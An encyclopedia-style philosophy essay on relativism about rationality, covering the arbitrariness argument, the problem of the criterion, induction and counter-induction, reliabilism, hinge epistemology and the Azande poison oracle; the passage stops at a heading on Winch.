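# Relativism about rationality and the argument that without absolute standards every judgement of rationality is arbitrary

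## The argument and its terms

Relativism about rationality is the view that beliefs are rational or irrational only relative to some set of standards, and that no such set is correct for everyone. It is a view in epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. An old worry is that if nothing makes one way of reasoning correct and another incorrect, someone who calls a belief irrational, or a person mad, may only be expressing dislike. Some philosophers accept this. Others find it absurd and conclude that some standards of reasoning must apply to everyone. Still others think the worry rests on a mistake.

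Bertrand Russell stated the worry in the chapter on David Hume in *A History of Western Philosophy* (1945). Hume, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, argued that past experience gives no reason to expect anything of the future. Russell wrote that if a broadly empirical philosophy has no answer to Hume, "there is no intellectual difference between sanity and insanity", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* quotes in its introduction. We could then condemn a lunatic who believes that he is a poached egg only for being in a minority or, since Russell did not want to assume democracy, because the government disagrees with him. Russell thought this a desperate position and hoped for a way out of it.

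### The five steps

Behind Russell's remark lies a longer train of thought, the arbitrariness argument. It concerns standards of reasoning, which are rules, or sets of rules, for what to believe given what evidence. An absolute standard is one that is correct for every reasoner, whatever that reasoner or their community accepts. The argument goes like this:

1. Circularity: nobody can justify a standard of reasoning except by relying on that same standard or on another one.
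2. Rivals: there are, or could be, coherent standards that conflict with one another.
3. Parity: so no standard is absolutely correct, and none is better than its rivals.
4. Arbitrariness: so anyone who follows their own standard does so arbitrarily.
5. Preference: so the words "irrational" and "mad" only voice a preference.

Suppose one weather forecaster predicts rain from past records and another from his dreams. Asked why she trusts records, the first will point out how well they have done so far, which is itself an appeal to the record. The second can likewise defend his dreams by citing a dream that they come true (Circularity). Their forecasts conflict, yet each can go on forecasting without self-contradiction (Rivals). Any third method used to judge between them would also need a defence, so neither method is correct absolutely or better than the other (Parity). Each forecaster then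 sticks to a method out of upbringing or comfort, and when she calls him irrational she is only reporting that she dislikes his method.

Each "so" in the list marks an inference that someone might reject. Parity also combines the claim that no standard is absolutely correct with the stronger claim that rival standards are all equally good, which is called equal validity. Neither claim follows directly from Circularity, since a standard might be correct even if nobody can show that it is without arguing in a circle.

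### Two directions

The argument assumes that if there is no absolute standard of rationality, then verdicts of irrationality are mere preferences. Some people deny that there is such a standard and conclude that these verdicts are mere preferences, while others hold that the verdicts are more than preferences and conclude that there must be an absolute standard.

Some people are convinced that there is no absolute standard and accept what seems to follow, that every judgement of rationality is arbitrary. Russell's examples were Jean-Jacques Rousseau and his followers, who, according to his chapter on Hume, agreed with Hume that no belief rests on reason and concluded that the heart is a better guide. This is partisan history (Russell goes on to connect Hume's scepticism with the growth of unreason in the nineteenth century), but one can certainly hold the position he describes. A similar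 position flourished in ethics. In *On Sanity in Thought and Art* (1962), the American philosopher Brand Blanshard described a school for whom "this is good" is an exclamation, a sort of cheer, neither true nor false. He added that Russell himself joined this school in middle life, while confessing that he did not like the theory but liked its competitors even less. Russell thus accepted mere preference as the basis for judgements of right and wrong, though he rejected it in the poached egg example.

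Those who run the argument backwards are convinced that its conclusion cannot be true. They hold that the man who thinks he is an egg is mistaken for some reason other than being outnumbered, and they infer that there must be an absolute standard. Russell leaned this way. He had already written in *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912) that we must either accept the principle of learning from experience on its "intrinsic evidence" or give up all justification for our expectations about the future. The German philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach reasoned similarly around 1930. Without the principle, he wrote, "arbitrariness would thereby enter into science", and any claim about nature would be compatible with what we have observed. John D. Norton's *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism* quotes both passages. Reichenbach concluded that science cannot do without the principle,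 which is weaker than saying that the principle is correct, and he did not think that anyone could prove it correct.

We can't reject an argument just because we find its conclusion unbearable, since a conclusion can be both dreadful and true. Russell, to his credit, spoke only of hoping. A more respectable version of the objection borrows from the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore. As Blanshard recounts, Moore was far more certain of ordinary things, such as the existence of matter and of other people, than of any argument philosophers had brought against them. Similarly, we can be more certain that the egg man has reasoned badly than that all five steps are sound. I think most readers will find this persuasive, but it shows only that some step fails, not which one. The faulty step might be Parity, in which case there may be an absolute standard after all, but it might just as well be Arbitrariness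 or Preference.

A further group of philosophers denies the conditional. They hold that no standard is absolutely correct, but that calling something "irrational" still does more than voice a taste. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relativism* mentions temperature as a case of harmless dependence, since the number we give to a temperature depends on the scale we use. A reading of twenty degrees doesn't thereby express the likes and dislikes of the thermometer's owner. The comparison has limited force, because Celsius and Fahrenheit readings can be converted into each other, whereas the record-keeper says rain and the dreamer says sun. But it does show that being relative to something is different from being a matter of preference, and that inferring one from the other takes an argument.

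### Relativism and its neighbours

A person's or community's epistemic system is the whole set of standards they reason by. It normally includes rules about perception, memory, testimony, logic and learning from experience, along with some ranking of these rules for cases where they conflict.

An absolute standard can be uncertain, unpopular or even unknown, and people who follow the same one can believe different things. A medieval farmer who believed that the sun goes round the earth and a modern astronomer who does not may both be following the absolute standard "believe what your evidence supports", on very different evidence. A case of relativism requires the evidence to be the same. The relativist holds that the same belief, on the same evidence, can be rational relative to one epistemic system and irrational relative to another, and that there is no further question of which system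 is right. On the philosopher Paul Boghossian's formulation, relativists claim to have found an unexpected extra term in the truths they discuss, so that "is rational" is short for "is rational relative to such-and-such a system".

This is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a local relativism, meaning that it concerns only one subject matter. A relativist about rationality can still say flatly that the man is not an egg. The relativist treats only the irrationality of his belief as relative. These are separate questions, because a false belief can be rational, as when a juror believes a well-prepared liar, and a true belief can be a lucky guess.

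Relativism also differs from scepticism, the view that no belief of the kind in question is justified by anyone's standards. The two are easy to confuse because both put the sane and the insane on a level. A sceptic holds that neither the egg man nor his neighbours are justified in their beliefs, whereas a relativist holds that the neighbours are justified relative to their own system, and that the egg man may be justified relative to his, if he really has a different one. Russell's remark, taken strictly, is about scepticism. In his Hume chapter he argues that if we reject induction (reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones), we have no reason to think that even our surest expectations, such as tomorrow's sunrise, are likelier to come true than not. That would leave everyone without justification. The arbitrariness argument relies instead on rival standards of equal standing, so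 an answer to one argument may not answer the other.

A third position is that there are no facts about rationality, relative or absolute. Relativists think that "his belief is irrational relative to our system" is true or false, in the way that a move is legal or illegal under the rules of chess. Someone who holds the third position may well agree, but denies that a person who calls a belief irrational as a criticism is stating any fact. The argument starts from something like relativism, but its last step, preference, amounts to a crude version of this third position.

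Anthropologists have collected many examples of beliefs and practices that strike outsiders as bizarre. These often make relativism attractive, partly because it spares us having to say who is in error. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, diversity alone does not establish relativism, since one party may be right and the others wrong. The parties may not even differ in their standards. Blanshard made this point about morals using the example of Aztec human sacrifice. People who sincerely believe that the crops will fail unless they appease a god may share our ends and be mistaken about the means. Likewise, two people who draw different conclusions may be applying the same standard to different background beliefs.

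This discussion concerns rational belief, which is distinct from rational action. Whether a belief is rational depends on its relation to the evidence, while whether an action is rational depends on how well it serves the agent's aims, given what the agent believes. An action can therefore be rational even when the belief behind it is not, as when the egg man avoids forks. A belief can also serve someone's aims despite the evidence against it. A patient with a poor prognosis, for example, may do better by expecting to recover. But Russell argued that if no belief were more rational than any other, no course of action could be either, because every course of action rests on beliefs. He added that Hume seems not to have noticed this. The arbitrariness argument, though primarily about belief, thus threatens judgements about conduct as well.

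### Three senses of "arbitrary"

Much of the argument's force comes from the word "arbitrary", which people use for different complaints. Sometimes they mean that a belief is groundless, in that the person holds it for no reason. Sometimes they mean that it rests on irrelevant grounds, such as habit, comfort or a coin toss, which have no bearing on truth or justification. And sometimes they mean only that the belief is contingent, in that the person could easily have believed otherwise.

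Contingency does not imply the other two. Suppose Anna believes the last train leaves at 11.40 because she read it on the departure board while taking a short cut through the station. If she had gone by the street, as she nearly did, she would have relied on an old timetable in her bag and believed 11.55. Her belief is highly contingent, but she has a reason for it, and the reason is good because station boards are a decent guide to when trains leave.

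Much the same goes for Anna's habit of trusting boards over old timetables. Perhaps she picked it up from a flatmate who had once missed a train and complained about it for a week. With a different flatmate she might have had a different habit. This tells us how she came by her way of forming beliefs about trains and leaves it entirely open whether it is a good way. (Irrelevant grounds, for their part, do not need contingency. A father who cannot bear to think his son guilty may believe in the boy's innocence on grounds that have nothing to do with the evidence, and nothing could easily have made him believe otherwise.)

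A defender of the arbitrariness argument will reply that Anna's case is harmless because nobody in the story disputes a further standard that favours boards over old timetables. When two people's most basic standards conflict, there is no further standard to appeal to, and an accident of upbringing may be the whole explanation of why each person reasons as they do. This is a serious point and may be correct. But it is an extra premise about basic standards, and it does not follow from the fact that we could easily have reasoned differently.

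The Arbitrariness step needs "arbitrary" to mean "based on irrelevant grounds". Contingency is too weak, as Anna shows. Groundlessness would be damaging if one could establish it, but one cannot just assume that basic standards are groundless, because someone who accepts a basic principle on what Russell called its intrinsic evidence does claim to have a reason of a sort. The argument looks stronger than it is when a writer establishes that our standards are contingent and then treats them as if they had been chosen by tossing a coin.

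### What "sane" adds to "rational"

The words "irrational" and "mad" in the Preference step are not interchangeable, though Russell moved freely between them. In "The Maniac", a chapter of *Orthodoxy* (1908), G. K. Chesterton called the madman "the man who has lost everything except his reason". If a man with delusions of persecution is told that nobody is plotting against him and that everyone denies it, he will answer that conspirators would deny it. His theory covers the facts as well as yours does. Chesterton's objection is that the theory is narrow. It explains everything, but in a small way, and the man has lost the humour, charity and plain experience that would have slowed him down. For Chesterton, then, sanity requires judgement and a sense of proportion as well as logical consistency.

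Blanshard used the words differently. His example is a man in an institution who talks sensibly until he mentions that he is Napoleon, and no evidence will change his mind. For Blanshard, a person is less than sane, which is the same as less than rational, to the extent that he has a belief that resists criticism from his experience as a whole. He thinks this is true of everyone to some degree. Part of his disagreement with Chesterton is verbal, since he means much more by "reason" than Chesterton, who means little more than the ability to connect one thing with another. They agree that a tidy, self-supporting set of beliefs is not enough to make a person sane.

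Chesterton and Blanshard differ, though, in a way that matters for Rivals. If Chesterton is right, the madman may have a complete and coherent way of thinking that no argument can dislodge, so he looks like a genuine rival. On Blanshard's account, the man who thinks he is Napoleon is at odds with his own experience. He presumably trusts his eyes and memory about nearly everything else, so one can fault him without using a standard he does not share.

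Chesterton and Blanshard both questioned the sanity of people who were not psychiatric patients. Chesterton said he heard the note of the asylum from half the professors of his day, particularly the materialists. Blanshard found linguistic philosophers, Freudians and people who treat moral judgements as exclamations all wanting in sanity. Since both men so regularly questioned the sanity of their opponents, one can see why somebody might come to believe the Preference step. But both also offered a test of sanity, and a reader can ask whether materialism or Freud's theory fails it.

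## Can a standard of reasoning be justified without circularity?

Chesterton and Blanshard each offered a test of sanity, but a person who fails such a test can ask why anyone should use it. Blanshard might answer that beliefs which stand up to experience as a whole have mostly turned out to be true, but he would then be using experience to justify relying on experience. According to the Circularity step, every defence of a standard of reasoning relies on some standard in this way.

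### Regress, circle or bare assumption

The argument goes back at least to the Pyrrhonian sceptics, an ancient Greek school known mainly through Sextus Empiricus (around 200 AD). They tried to suspend judgement on everything, including whether knowledge is possible. Howard Sankey, in *Scepticism, relativism and the argument from the criterion* (2012), retells their example of a tower that looks round from a distance and square from close up. To decide which appearance to trust, we need a criterion, such as "trust the closer view". If someone asks why we should trust the closer view, we have three options. We can cite a further criterion, such as that a view showing more detail is better, but then we have to defend that one, and so on without end. We can appeal to the original criterion by saying that the closer view proved right whenever we walked up to a tower, which is circular. Or we can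 assume the criterion without giving a reason.

Sextus thought that none of these could justify a criterion. An endless chain never reaches anything that supports the rest, a circular argument assumes what is in question, and if we may simply assume a criterion, so may our opponents. He applied this argument to the philosophical schools of his day. The Stoics and their rivals had different criteria of truth, and they needed an agreed criterion to settle which one was right.

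Philosophers call the difficulty of justifying a standard of reasoning without circularity the problem of the criterion. Any defence of a standard seems to stop at something undefended, go in a circle, or continue without end. It is hard to think of a fourth option, but it takes a further argument to show that all three leave us without justification. Foundationalists hold that some beliefs can support others without needing support themselves. Coherentists think beliefs can support one another, and infinitists think an endless chain of reasons is acceptable.

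### Hume and the counter-inductivist

Hume's argument about induction is the best-known case. Bread has always nourished us, so we expect the next loaf to nourish us too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on induction, Hume held that this inference assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. We can't prove the assumption by pure logic, because the course of nature could change without contradiction. We can't support it from experience either. The future has resembled the past so far, but this is evidence about tomorrow only if we already assume that the resemblance will continue. Hume concluded that we make such inferences out of custom, a kind of natural instinct, but he did not suggest that we stop making them.

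Some philosophers of science, including Norton, deny that all inductions rely on a single general assumption. The future resembles the past in some ways and not in others. A woman who has been under forty on every birthday so far should not expect to be under forty on all her future birthdays. Perhaps each induction relies on its own factual assumption, about bread or birthdays for example, which we support by another induction with an assumption of its own. This replaces Hume's circle with a regress. Norton believes the regress ends harmlessly, but others think it is no better than the circle.

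A counter-inductivist expects the future to differ from the past. Suppose Vera eats bread every morning because it has always nourished her. Otto, a counter-inductivist, expects each loaf to poison her because of the same record, and he has been wrong every day for thirty years. When Vera points this out, Otto replies that his failures give him confidence, because a method that has always failed should, by counter-induction, succeed tomorrow. She objects that he is using counter-induction to defend counter-induction. He asks how she defends induction, and she can only say that it has worked so far and will therefore go on working, which is itself an induction. Skillful Reasoning's *Hume's Problem of Induction* presents a similar exchange, and the philosopher of science Wesley Salmon was discussing such a defence in 1963.

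Both defences apply a rule to its own track record and conclude that the rule will do well. Vera's confidence grows as her rule succeeds, but Otto's defence works only as long as his rule keeps failing. If the bread began to make Vera ill and Otto was right every day for the next forty years, his rule would lead him to expect to be wrong. It is odd to have to distrust a method because it has worked for a long time. But to count this against Otto, Vera must assume that success is evidence for a method, and Otto will reject that assumption as an inductivist's prejudice.

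### From unjustified standards to local ones

Sankey is not a relativist, but he thinks the main argument for relativism comes from the sceptics. In his reconstruction, we can support any rule for forming beliefs by another rule, by itself or not at all, and none of these justifies it. People therefore adopt the rule through "an irrational leap of faith, a subjective personal commitment or an arbitrary convention". The same goes for every other rule, so all rules equally lack justification. A belief can then be justified only by conforming to the rules in force where the believer is. On this view, an eighteenth-century chemist who explained burning by phlogiston (a substance that burning things supposedly released) and one who explained it by oxygen could each be justified by the rules of their own tradition, and neither would be more justified than the other.

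People often argue for relativism from the lack of neutral ground between rival traditions, but Sankey considers his argument more basic. Even if the two chemists agreed on a standard that settled their dispute, one could still ask what justifies it, and the answers would be the same three unsatisfactory ones.

The philosopher Michael Williams states the argument in terms of whole frameworks, or epistemic systems. Whenever we ask whether a belief is justified, we rely on some framework. If we ask whether the framework is justified, we rely on it again, so the best we can hope for is that it meets its own standards. Any coherent framework can do that, so all coherent frameworks are equally defensible. An incoherent framework fails its own standards, as when a boy believes everything his uncle tells him and his uncle tells him not to. Even this argument therefore allows that some ways of reasoning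 are worse than others, though it still counts many as equally defensible.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology and Relativism*, Williams also declines the relativist label and defends a form of contextualism inspired by Ludwig Wittgenstein. On his view, someone who challenges a belief needs a reason for the challenge, just as the believer may need a reason for the belief, so a bare "and how do you know that?" does not always call for an answer.

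Both versions depend on the claim that if no standard has a non-circular justification, then none is better justified than any other. That is true only if circular support provides no justification and a standard needs a supporting argument to be justified.

### Is circular support worthless?

A circular argument that includes its conclusion among its premises begs the question and is plainly worthless, since we could prove anything that way. A rule-circular argument uses a rule to support that same rule, but does not state it as a premise. Paul Boghossian, in *Knowledge of Logic* (2001), discusses modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer "q" from "p" and "if p, then q". We can defend this rule by explaining that, given what "if" means, "q" must be true whenever "p" and "if p, then q" are both true. But to complete this explanation, we have to use modus ponens at least once.

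Boghossian thinks we must allow some circular arguments of this kind. If we ban them, we can't justify any basic rule of logic, and he argues that we would then have no right to use those rules either. But the sceptic used logic to reach this result, so if nobody may rely on logic, nobody may rely on the sceptic's argument. A sceptic could reply that he is using our rules only to show that they lead to trouble. Still, anyone who asserts as an established truth that no standard is justified must explain what established it. This includes anyone who makes the arbitrariness argument, because that claim is one of its steps towards Parity.

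William Alston argued in "Epistemic Circularity" (1986) that a circular argument can sometimes justify its conclusion. We can check our eyesight only by relying on our senses, but we may be justified in believing what we see before we have shown that sight is reliable. We can then collect many cases in which sight was accurate and conclude that it is generally reliable. This argument is useless from the start only if we must know that a method is reliable before we can learn anything from it. Boghossian rejects the parallel requirement for inferences as far too strong.

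People can support absurd rules in this way too, which Boghossian calls the problem of bad company. One such rule lets us infer from any claim that all snow is white. If we assume that today is Tuesday, the rule lets us infer that all snow is white. So if today is Tuesday, all snow is white. Since we could have started from any other claim, we can conclude that the rule never leads from truth to falsehood. Alston's approach faces a similar problem. Martin Kusch, in *Epistemic Relativism, Scepticism, Pluralism* (2016), recounts how Alston went on to argue at length that mystical experience of God is in much the same position as sight, since we cannot show without circularity that either is reliable.

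Boghossian's remedy is to accept rule-circular support only for rules that fix the meaning of our logical words. Somebody who never reasoned by modus ponens would not mean what we mean by "if", whereas the rule about snow does not fix the meaning of any word. This may work for logic, but it is much less promising for induction. Vera and Otto seem to mean the same things by "bread" and "tomorrow", and they disagree about what to expect.

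Other defenders of circular support claim less for it. The British philosopher David Papineau says that an inductive argument for induction is "not supposed to do very much". It cannot convert Otto or a sceptic, but it checks whether our beliefs about induction fit with the rest of what we believe. Induction could have failed this check, since it might have had a dreadful record. But Otto's rule passes a similar check, so passing cannot by itself make either rule better than the other.

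### Reliability without proof

Being justified is different from being able to give a justification. A child who sees that it is raining is justified in believing so, although she could not defend the reliability of sight. Reliabilists explain this by saying that a belief is justified if it comes from a method that in fact tends to produce true beliefs, whether or not anyone has shown that it does. If they are right, Circularity could be true and still give little support to relativism. On their view, if bread goes on nourishing people and the world stays regular in other ways, Vera's beliefs about tomorrow are justified and Otto's are not, even though neither can prove it to the other.

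Many philosophers think this makes justification too easy. In his half of Boghossian and Williamson's *Blind Reasoning*, Boghossian repeats Laurence BonJour's story of Norman, who has perfectly reliable clairvoyant powers but no evidence that he or anyone else has them. One day Norman finds himself believing that the President is in New York. He is right, but it seems irresponsible of him to believe it. Boghossian adds a case from mathematics. Someone might learn that three numbers are positive whole numbers and at once conclude that the cubes of the first two do not add up to the cube of the third. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem guarantees that this inference never goes wrong, but a person who has never heard of the theorem and just leaps to the conclusion is not justified.

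Jonathan Vogel raised another difficulty, known as the bootstrapping objection. In his example, a driver called Roxanne trusts her petrol gauge without ever having checked it. When it reads full, she believes that the tank is full, and because the gauge is in fact reliable, the reliabilist must agree that she is justified. She can also see that the gauge reads full, so she concludes from the two beliefs that it was accurate this time. After a month of this she infers that the gauge is reliable, without ever having looked in the tank. She has not learned anything about the gauge, but it is hard for a reliabilist to say where she went wrong, since she began with justified beliefs and each inference seems legitimate.

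The objection damages some circular arguments more than others. Roxanne's procedure could never have told her that the gauge was faulty. A person who checks her eyesight only by looking again is in nearly the same position, though touch and other people's reports help her a little. The track record of induction is better. Yesterday Vera predicted that the bread would nourish her, then ate it and found that it did. Her prediction could have been wrong, and she did not use induction to check it. Otto accepts the same record. Vera relies on induction only when she moves from the record to tomorrow, the step for which Hume said she would need it.

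The reliabilist's answer is also conditional. If induction is reliable, we are justified in using it, and Otto can make the same claim about his own rule. The two conditionals are equally easy to assert, but Vera and Otto make conflicting predictions about the same loaf, and one method may be reliable while the other is not. Reliabilism therefore blocks the inference from Circularity to Parity. (Sankey answers the relativist in a similar way, by comparing the reliability of different standards.) But reliabilism does not give someone using one of these methods a way to tell which is better.

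### Entitlement and the meaning of "reasonable"

Another possibility is that some assumptions do not need evidence. Crispin Wright, a British philosopher, argues that we can be entitled to an assumption without having argued for it. Roughly, this happens when an inquiry depends on the assumption, we have no sufficient reason to doubt it, and any attempt to support it would rest on further assumptions that are no more secure. A bookkeeper adding up a column of figures assumes that her mind is working properly. She could test her arithmetic first, but she would have to trust her mind during the test. Wright holds that we are entitled to assume that nature is uniform.

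Salmon complained that accepting such unsupported postulates amounts to "making scientific method a matter of faith", which seems a little harsh. A more serious worry is that entitlement covers so many systems. Kusch quotes a principle from Boghossian on which each of us is entitled to use the epistemic system we find ourselves with, without first arguing that it is correct. Boghossian is a well-known critic of relativism, but Kusch points out that a relativist can use the principle too. If Otto grew up as a counter-inductivist, he is entitled to his system just as Vera is to hers. Entitlement may answer the sceptic, who says that neither of them has any right to their starting point, but we need something more to show that Vera's is better.

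P. F. Strawson's *Introduction to Logical Theory* (1952) argues that it is part of the meaning of "reasonable" that we proportion our beliefs to the evidence, and that many varied favourable cases are strong evidence for a generalisation. We can ask whether a particular induction is reasonable, just as we can ask whether a particular act is legal. But it makes no sense to ask whether the whole legal system is legal, because there is no further law to consult, and Strawson thinks it is similarly confused to ask whether induction in general is reasonable. If he is right, Otto is unreasonable because of what the word means, and calling him unreasonable does not just express a preference.

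BonJour objects that we wanted to know whether inductive conclusions are likely to be true, and a definition cannot settle that. Strawson conceded that whether induction will keep succeeding is a separate, factual question. The comparison with law is awkward for anyone who hopes to refute relativism, since an act can be legal in one country and illegal in another. Otto's people might have a word, "otsonable", for beliefs that conform to counter-induction. Otto would admit that his beliefs are unreasonable and add that Vera's are not otsonable. Strawson's reply correctly explains why we call Otto unreasonable, but it does not show why anyone should aim to be reasonable rather than otsonable.

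### Hinges

In his posthumous *On Certainty*, Wittgenstein compared some of our convictions to hinges, which must stay put for a door to turn. One such conviction is normally that the earth existed long before we were born. A historian who seriously doubted this would have no way of dating documents or weighing testimony, so her doubt would not make her more careful. On one common reading, hinges are neither justified nor unjustified, because we assess justification only within inquiries that take them for granted. The sceptic would then be mistaken to demand a justification for hinges, or to infer from the lack of one that we hold them irrationally.

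Philosophers who accept this broad picture disagree about what hinges are. Duncan Pritchard thinks that we have no rational grounds for them. In his view, a person's particular hinges, such as those about her name or her home town, all express one underlying conviction that she is not radically mistaken in her beliefs. Annalisa Coliva argues that hinges are part of what it is to be rational. In her view, we have no evidence for general assumptions such as the existence of physical objects, but gathering and weighing evidence depends on them. The sceptic may still feel that these philosophers have only renamed bare assumptions. They can reply that hinges differ from assumptions we could easily drop, because without hinges nobody could inquire into anything, even into whether the hinges themselves are true.

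This reply works best if everyone has the same hinges, and philosophers currently disagree about whether everyone does. Wittgenstein described imaginary tribes who lack some of our certainties, which encourages a relativist reading. Pritchard, Coliva and Danièle Moyal-Sharrock point to passages in which he seems to allow that all human beings share some hinges, and they consider this a serious objection to relativism. Kusch thinks it counts only against an extreme relativism that no one has ever held. He says a sensible relativist can accept a common core of beliefs and abilities, because the core and experience together still leave open much of what people come to believe.

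Both sides may be right about different disputes. If the common core includes learning from experience, it excludes Otto, and the rivalry that looks most threatening in theory never arises among human beings. But the common core may not help settle whether to trust a holy book over a telescope. And even if all human beings share a hinge, it could still be mistaken.

### Why not scepticism?

Markus Seidel, a German philosopher, doubts that relativism would follow even if all these replies failed and no standard had any justification. J. Adam Carter, in *The Pyrrhonian Argument for Epistemic Relativism* (2016), also concludes that the argument from the sceptics to relativism fails. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Carter points out that Sankey's relativist takes it for granted that foundationalism, coherentism and infinitism are all mistaken. Both critics then ask why the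 relativist stops at relativism instead of going on to scepticism. If a standard has nothing in its favour, it is hard to see how a belief could gain anything by conforming to it. The claim that all standards equally lack justification sounds like an argument for scepticism, and Sextus himself drew that conclusion and suspended judgement.

One answer is to distinguish weak from strong justification. According to *Constructively engaging with relativism*, Sankey's review of Seidel's 2014 book, a belief is weakly justified if it conforms to some standard, whether or not that standard is justified, and strongly justified only if the standard is justified too. The relativist can then say that we have weak justification but nobody has strong justification. This makes relativism consistent, but it is not clear that weak justification is worth having. Otto's belief that the next loaf will kill Vera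 is also weakly justified, and a sceptic could agree that beliefs conform to standards, as moves conform to the rules of a game, without thinking that this gives us any reason to believe them.

The relativist can also challenge a premise that sceptics rarely defend, which is that at most one party to a dispute is right. Carter, following Markus Lammenranta, notes that sceptics presuppose this when they tell us to suspend judgement about a dispute that has no resolution. A relativist about rationality denies it, at least where the parties are arguing over what it is rational to believe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steven Hales goes further and holds that relativism is the most viable conclusion for anyone who faces a dispute with no resolution and does not want to be a sceptic. But this helps only people who already have some independent reason to think that both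 parties could be right. It also doesn't make the facts relative, since whether a loaf of bread will nourish someone does not depend on whether it is rational to expect it to.

Kusch offers the relativist a more ambitious answer. We are sure that we know many ordinary things, and the sceptic's argument threatens this only if knowledge requires standards that we could show to be correct without a regress, a circle or an accidental starting point. The relativist can reject this requirement and preserve our ordinary knowledge by demanding less of justification and letting standards vary between communities. But Kusch admits that foundationalists, coherentists and reliabilists also demand less of justification without becoming relativists. A relativist would have to show that each of their theories works only in a relativist version, so the problem of the criterion is, as he says, "no shortcut"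 to relativism.

Pritchard and Boghossian have both asked why a relativist should trust the beliefs her system gives her if she thinks it is no better than any other. Kusch replies that she can look at her standards in two ways. When she is forming beliefs, her own standards seem right to her and other people's do not. Kusch thinks this gives her some reason to rely on hers, much as an apple's looking red gives her some reason to think it is red. When she steps back, as an anthropologist might, she sees that she has her standards through upbringing and that other people's seem just as right to them. She can move between these points of view without merging them. David Wong has defended a similar position about morality, which he traces to the Daoist philosopher Zhuang Zhou in the fourth century BC.

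The feeling of rightness probably cannot survive the step back. When Anna learns that she prefers station boards only because of her flatmate, she can check whether the boards are accurate. The relativist can check her basic standards only by using those same standards. Kusch does not dismiss the feeling as mere familiarity, because our inquiries would then lose their point for us. That is a reason to hope that the feeling is a guide to something, but it is not evidence that it is. The same reason also applies to Otto as much as to Vera, provided that counter-induction has ever really seemed right to anyone.

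## Do people really reason by rival standards?

Otto is invented, and anthropologists do not seem to have found anyone like him. The Rivals step does not depend on real examples, since it requires only that there are or could be coherent standards that conflict. But a rival standard is harder to dismiss if a whole society has lived by it. Philosophers have taken most of their real examples from a Central African people who used poisoned chickens as an oracle and from Galileo's quarrel with the Church.

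### The poison oracle

The British anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard lived among the Azande in the late 1920s, mainly in what is now South Sudan, and described their beliefs in *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* (1937). The Azande believed that some people are witches, who carry a witchcraft substance in their bodies and can injure or kill others. They did not blame witches for everything. If a farmer spoiled his crop through inexperience, they considered him incompetent. But they believed any death could be the work of a witch, and the dead person's family had to find the culprit and take revenge.

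The Azande used a poison oracle to identify the witch, and *Partial Structures and the Logic of Azande* (French 2011) describes the procedure in detail. The operator asked a question, fed a chicken a paste made from a forest creeper, and took its death or survival as the answer. He then tested a second chicken, which had to meet the opposite fate. If both chickens died or both survived, the results contradicted each other and the Azande threw out the verdict.

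When a valid verdict turned out to be wrong, the Azande agreed that this needed explaining, and they explained it by witchcraft, sorcery or a broken taboo. *Understanding in Philosophical Anthropology* (1970) presents this as a closed system of thought that accounts for its own failures. Evans-Pritchard kept a supply of the poison and ran his own household by the oracle. He remarks that this was as satisfactory a way of managing his affairs as any other he knew, in a passage that Dennis and Rooke quote in *Zande magic and the Dawkins delusion*.

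Philosophers have been most interested in how the Azande think witchcraft is inherited. According to the Azande, a male witch passes the witchcraft substance to all his sons, and a female witch to all her daughters. Since a Zande clan is a group of people related through the male line, it seems to follow that if one man is a witch, so is every other man in his clan. Evans-Pritchard put this to the Azande, who saw the argument's point but did not accept its conclusion. In practice they suspected only the close paternal relatives of a known witch. He explained that "they have no theoretical interest in the subject" and that they never had to face the problem in daily life.

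Revenge raised a similar difficulty. A bereaved family used magic to kill the guilty witch, and when somebody in the neighbourhood died, the oracle confirmed that the magic had worked. But the dead person's family also blamed a witch and set out to avenge the death, so the same death was treated as both a punishment and a murder. Hardly anyone noticed, because families kept the names of their victims secret. The princes, however, knew about every death in their provinces. When Evans-Pritchard asked one prince, Gangura, how he reconciled the two accounts, Gangura smiled and admitted that all was not well with the present system.

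### Did the Azande have a different logic?

Some sociologists and philosophers have concluded that the Azande reasoned by a logic of their own. One of them, Richard Jennings, argues that contradictions are objectionable only when they cause practical trouble. If someone tells us that it is raining and not raining, the trouble is that we can't both take the umbrella and leave it at home. Zande beliefs about the inheritance of witchcraft caused no such trouble, so on his view there was no contradiction in Zande thought.

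David Cooper proposed in 1975 that the Azande used a logic with three truth values: true, false and indeterminate. If it is indeterminate whether witchcraft is always inherited, the unwelcome conclusion no longer follows. Merrilee Salmon replied that Cooper would also have to treat "not all Azande are witches" as indeterminate, but the Azande thought it was true. They sometimes opened a corpse to look for witchcraft substance and did not always find it.

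Salmon and Timm Triplett both think ordinary logic adequately describes Azande reasoning. When Evans-Pritchard pressed them, some Azande said that witchcraft substance can stay "cool" and inactive, and others that only close relatives inherit it. These replies are reasonable, because when premises lead to a conclusion we are sure is false, at least one premise must be false, and the Azande looked for one to give up. Jennings objects that these were individual improvisations and not part of established Zande thought. That may be so, but those individuals were still reasoning in a familiar way.

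French points out that the Azande rejected contradictory verdicts about chickens, because nobody could act on them, but tolerated inconsistencies in the theory of witchcraft, which they admitted they did not fully understand. He compares this with a layperson's understanding of electricity. Most of us would soon contradict ourselves if an engineer questioned us about what happens inside a plug socket, but we would not conclude that our logic differed from the engineer's.

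The Azande's trust in the oracle as a source of evidence is a better candidate for a rival standard. Evans-Pritchard distinguished between logical and scientific thought. A potter who blames a broken pot on grit in the clay, and checks the pieces, is both logical and scientific, while a man who blames an illness on witchcraft, and asks the oracle for the witch's name, is logical but unscientific. They argue in the same way from different beliefs about causes. The Azande also insisted that magic must be proved by experience, although they rarely gave it a hard test, since they made rain magic in the rainy season. One can therefore see them as learning from experience, as everyone does, but carelessly in this area. However, they never let any failure count against the oracle itself. If that was a fixed rule and not just carelessness, it was a standard that science does not share.

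The evidence comes largely from one gifted observer, E. E. Evans-Pritchard, who wanted to show European readers that Zande beliefs were coherent. Geschiere, in *Rereading Witchcraft, oracles, and magic among the Azande, fifty-five years later*, contrasts Evans-Pritchard's orderly system of explanation with more recent studies of witchcraft, which emphasise uncertainty and disorder. The Azande may have been less systematic than philosophers have portrayed them.

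### Winch and the bridgehead

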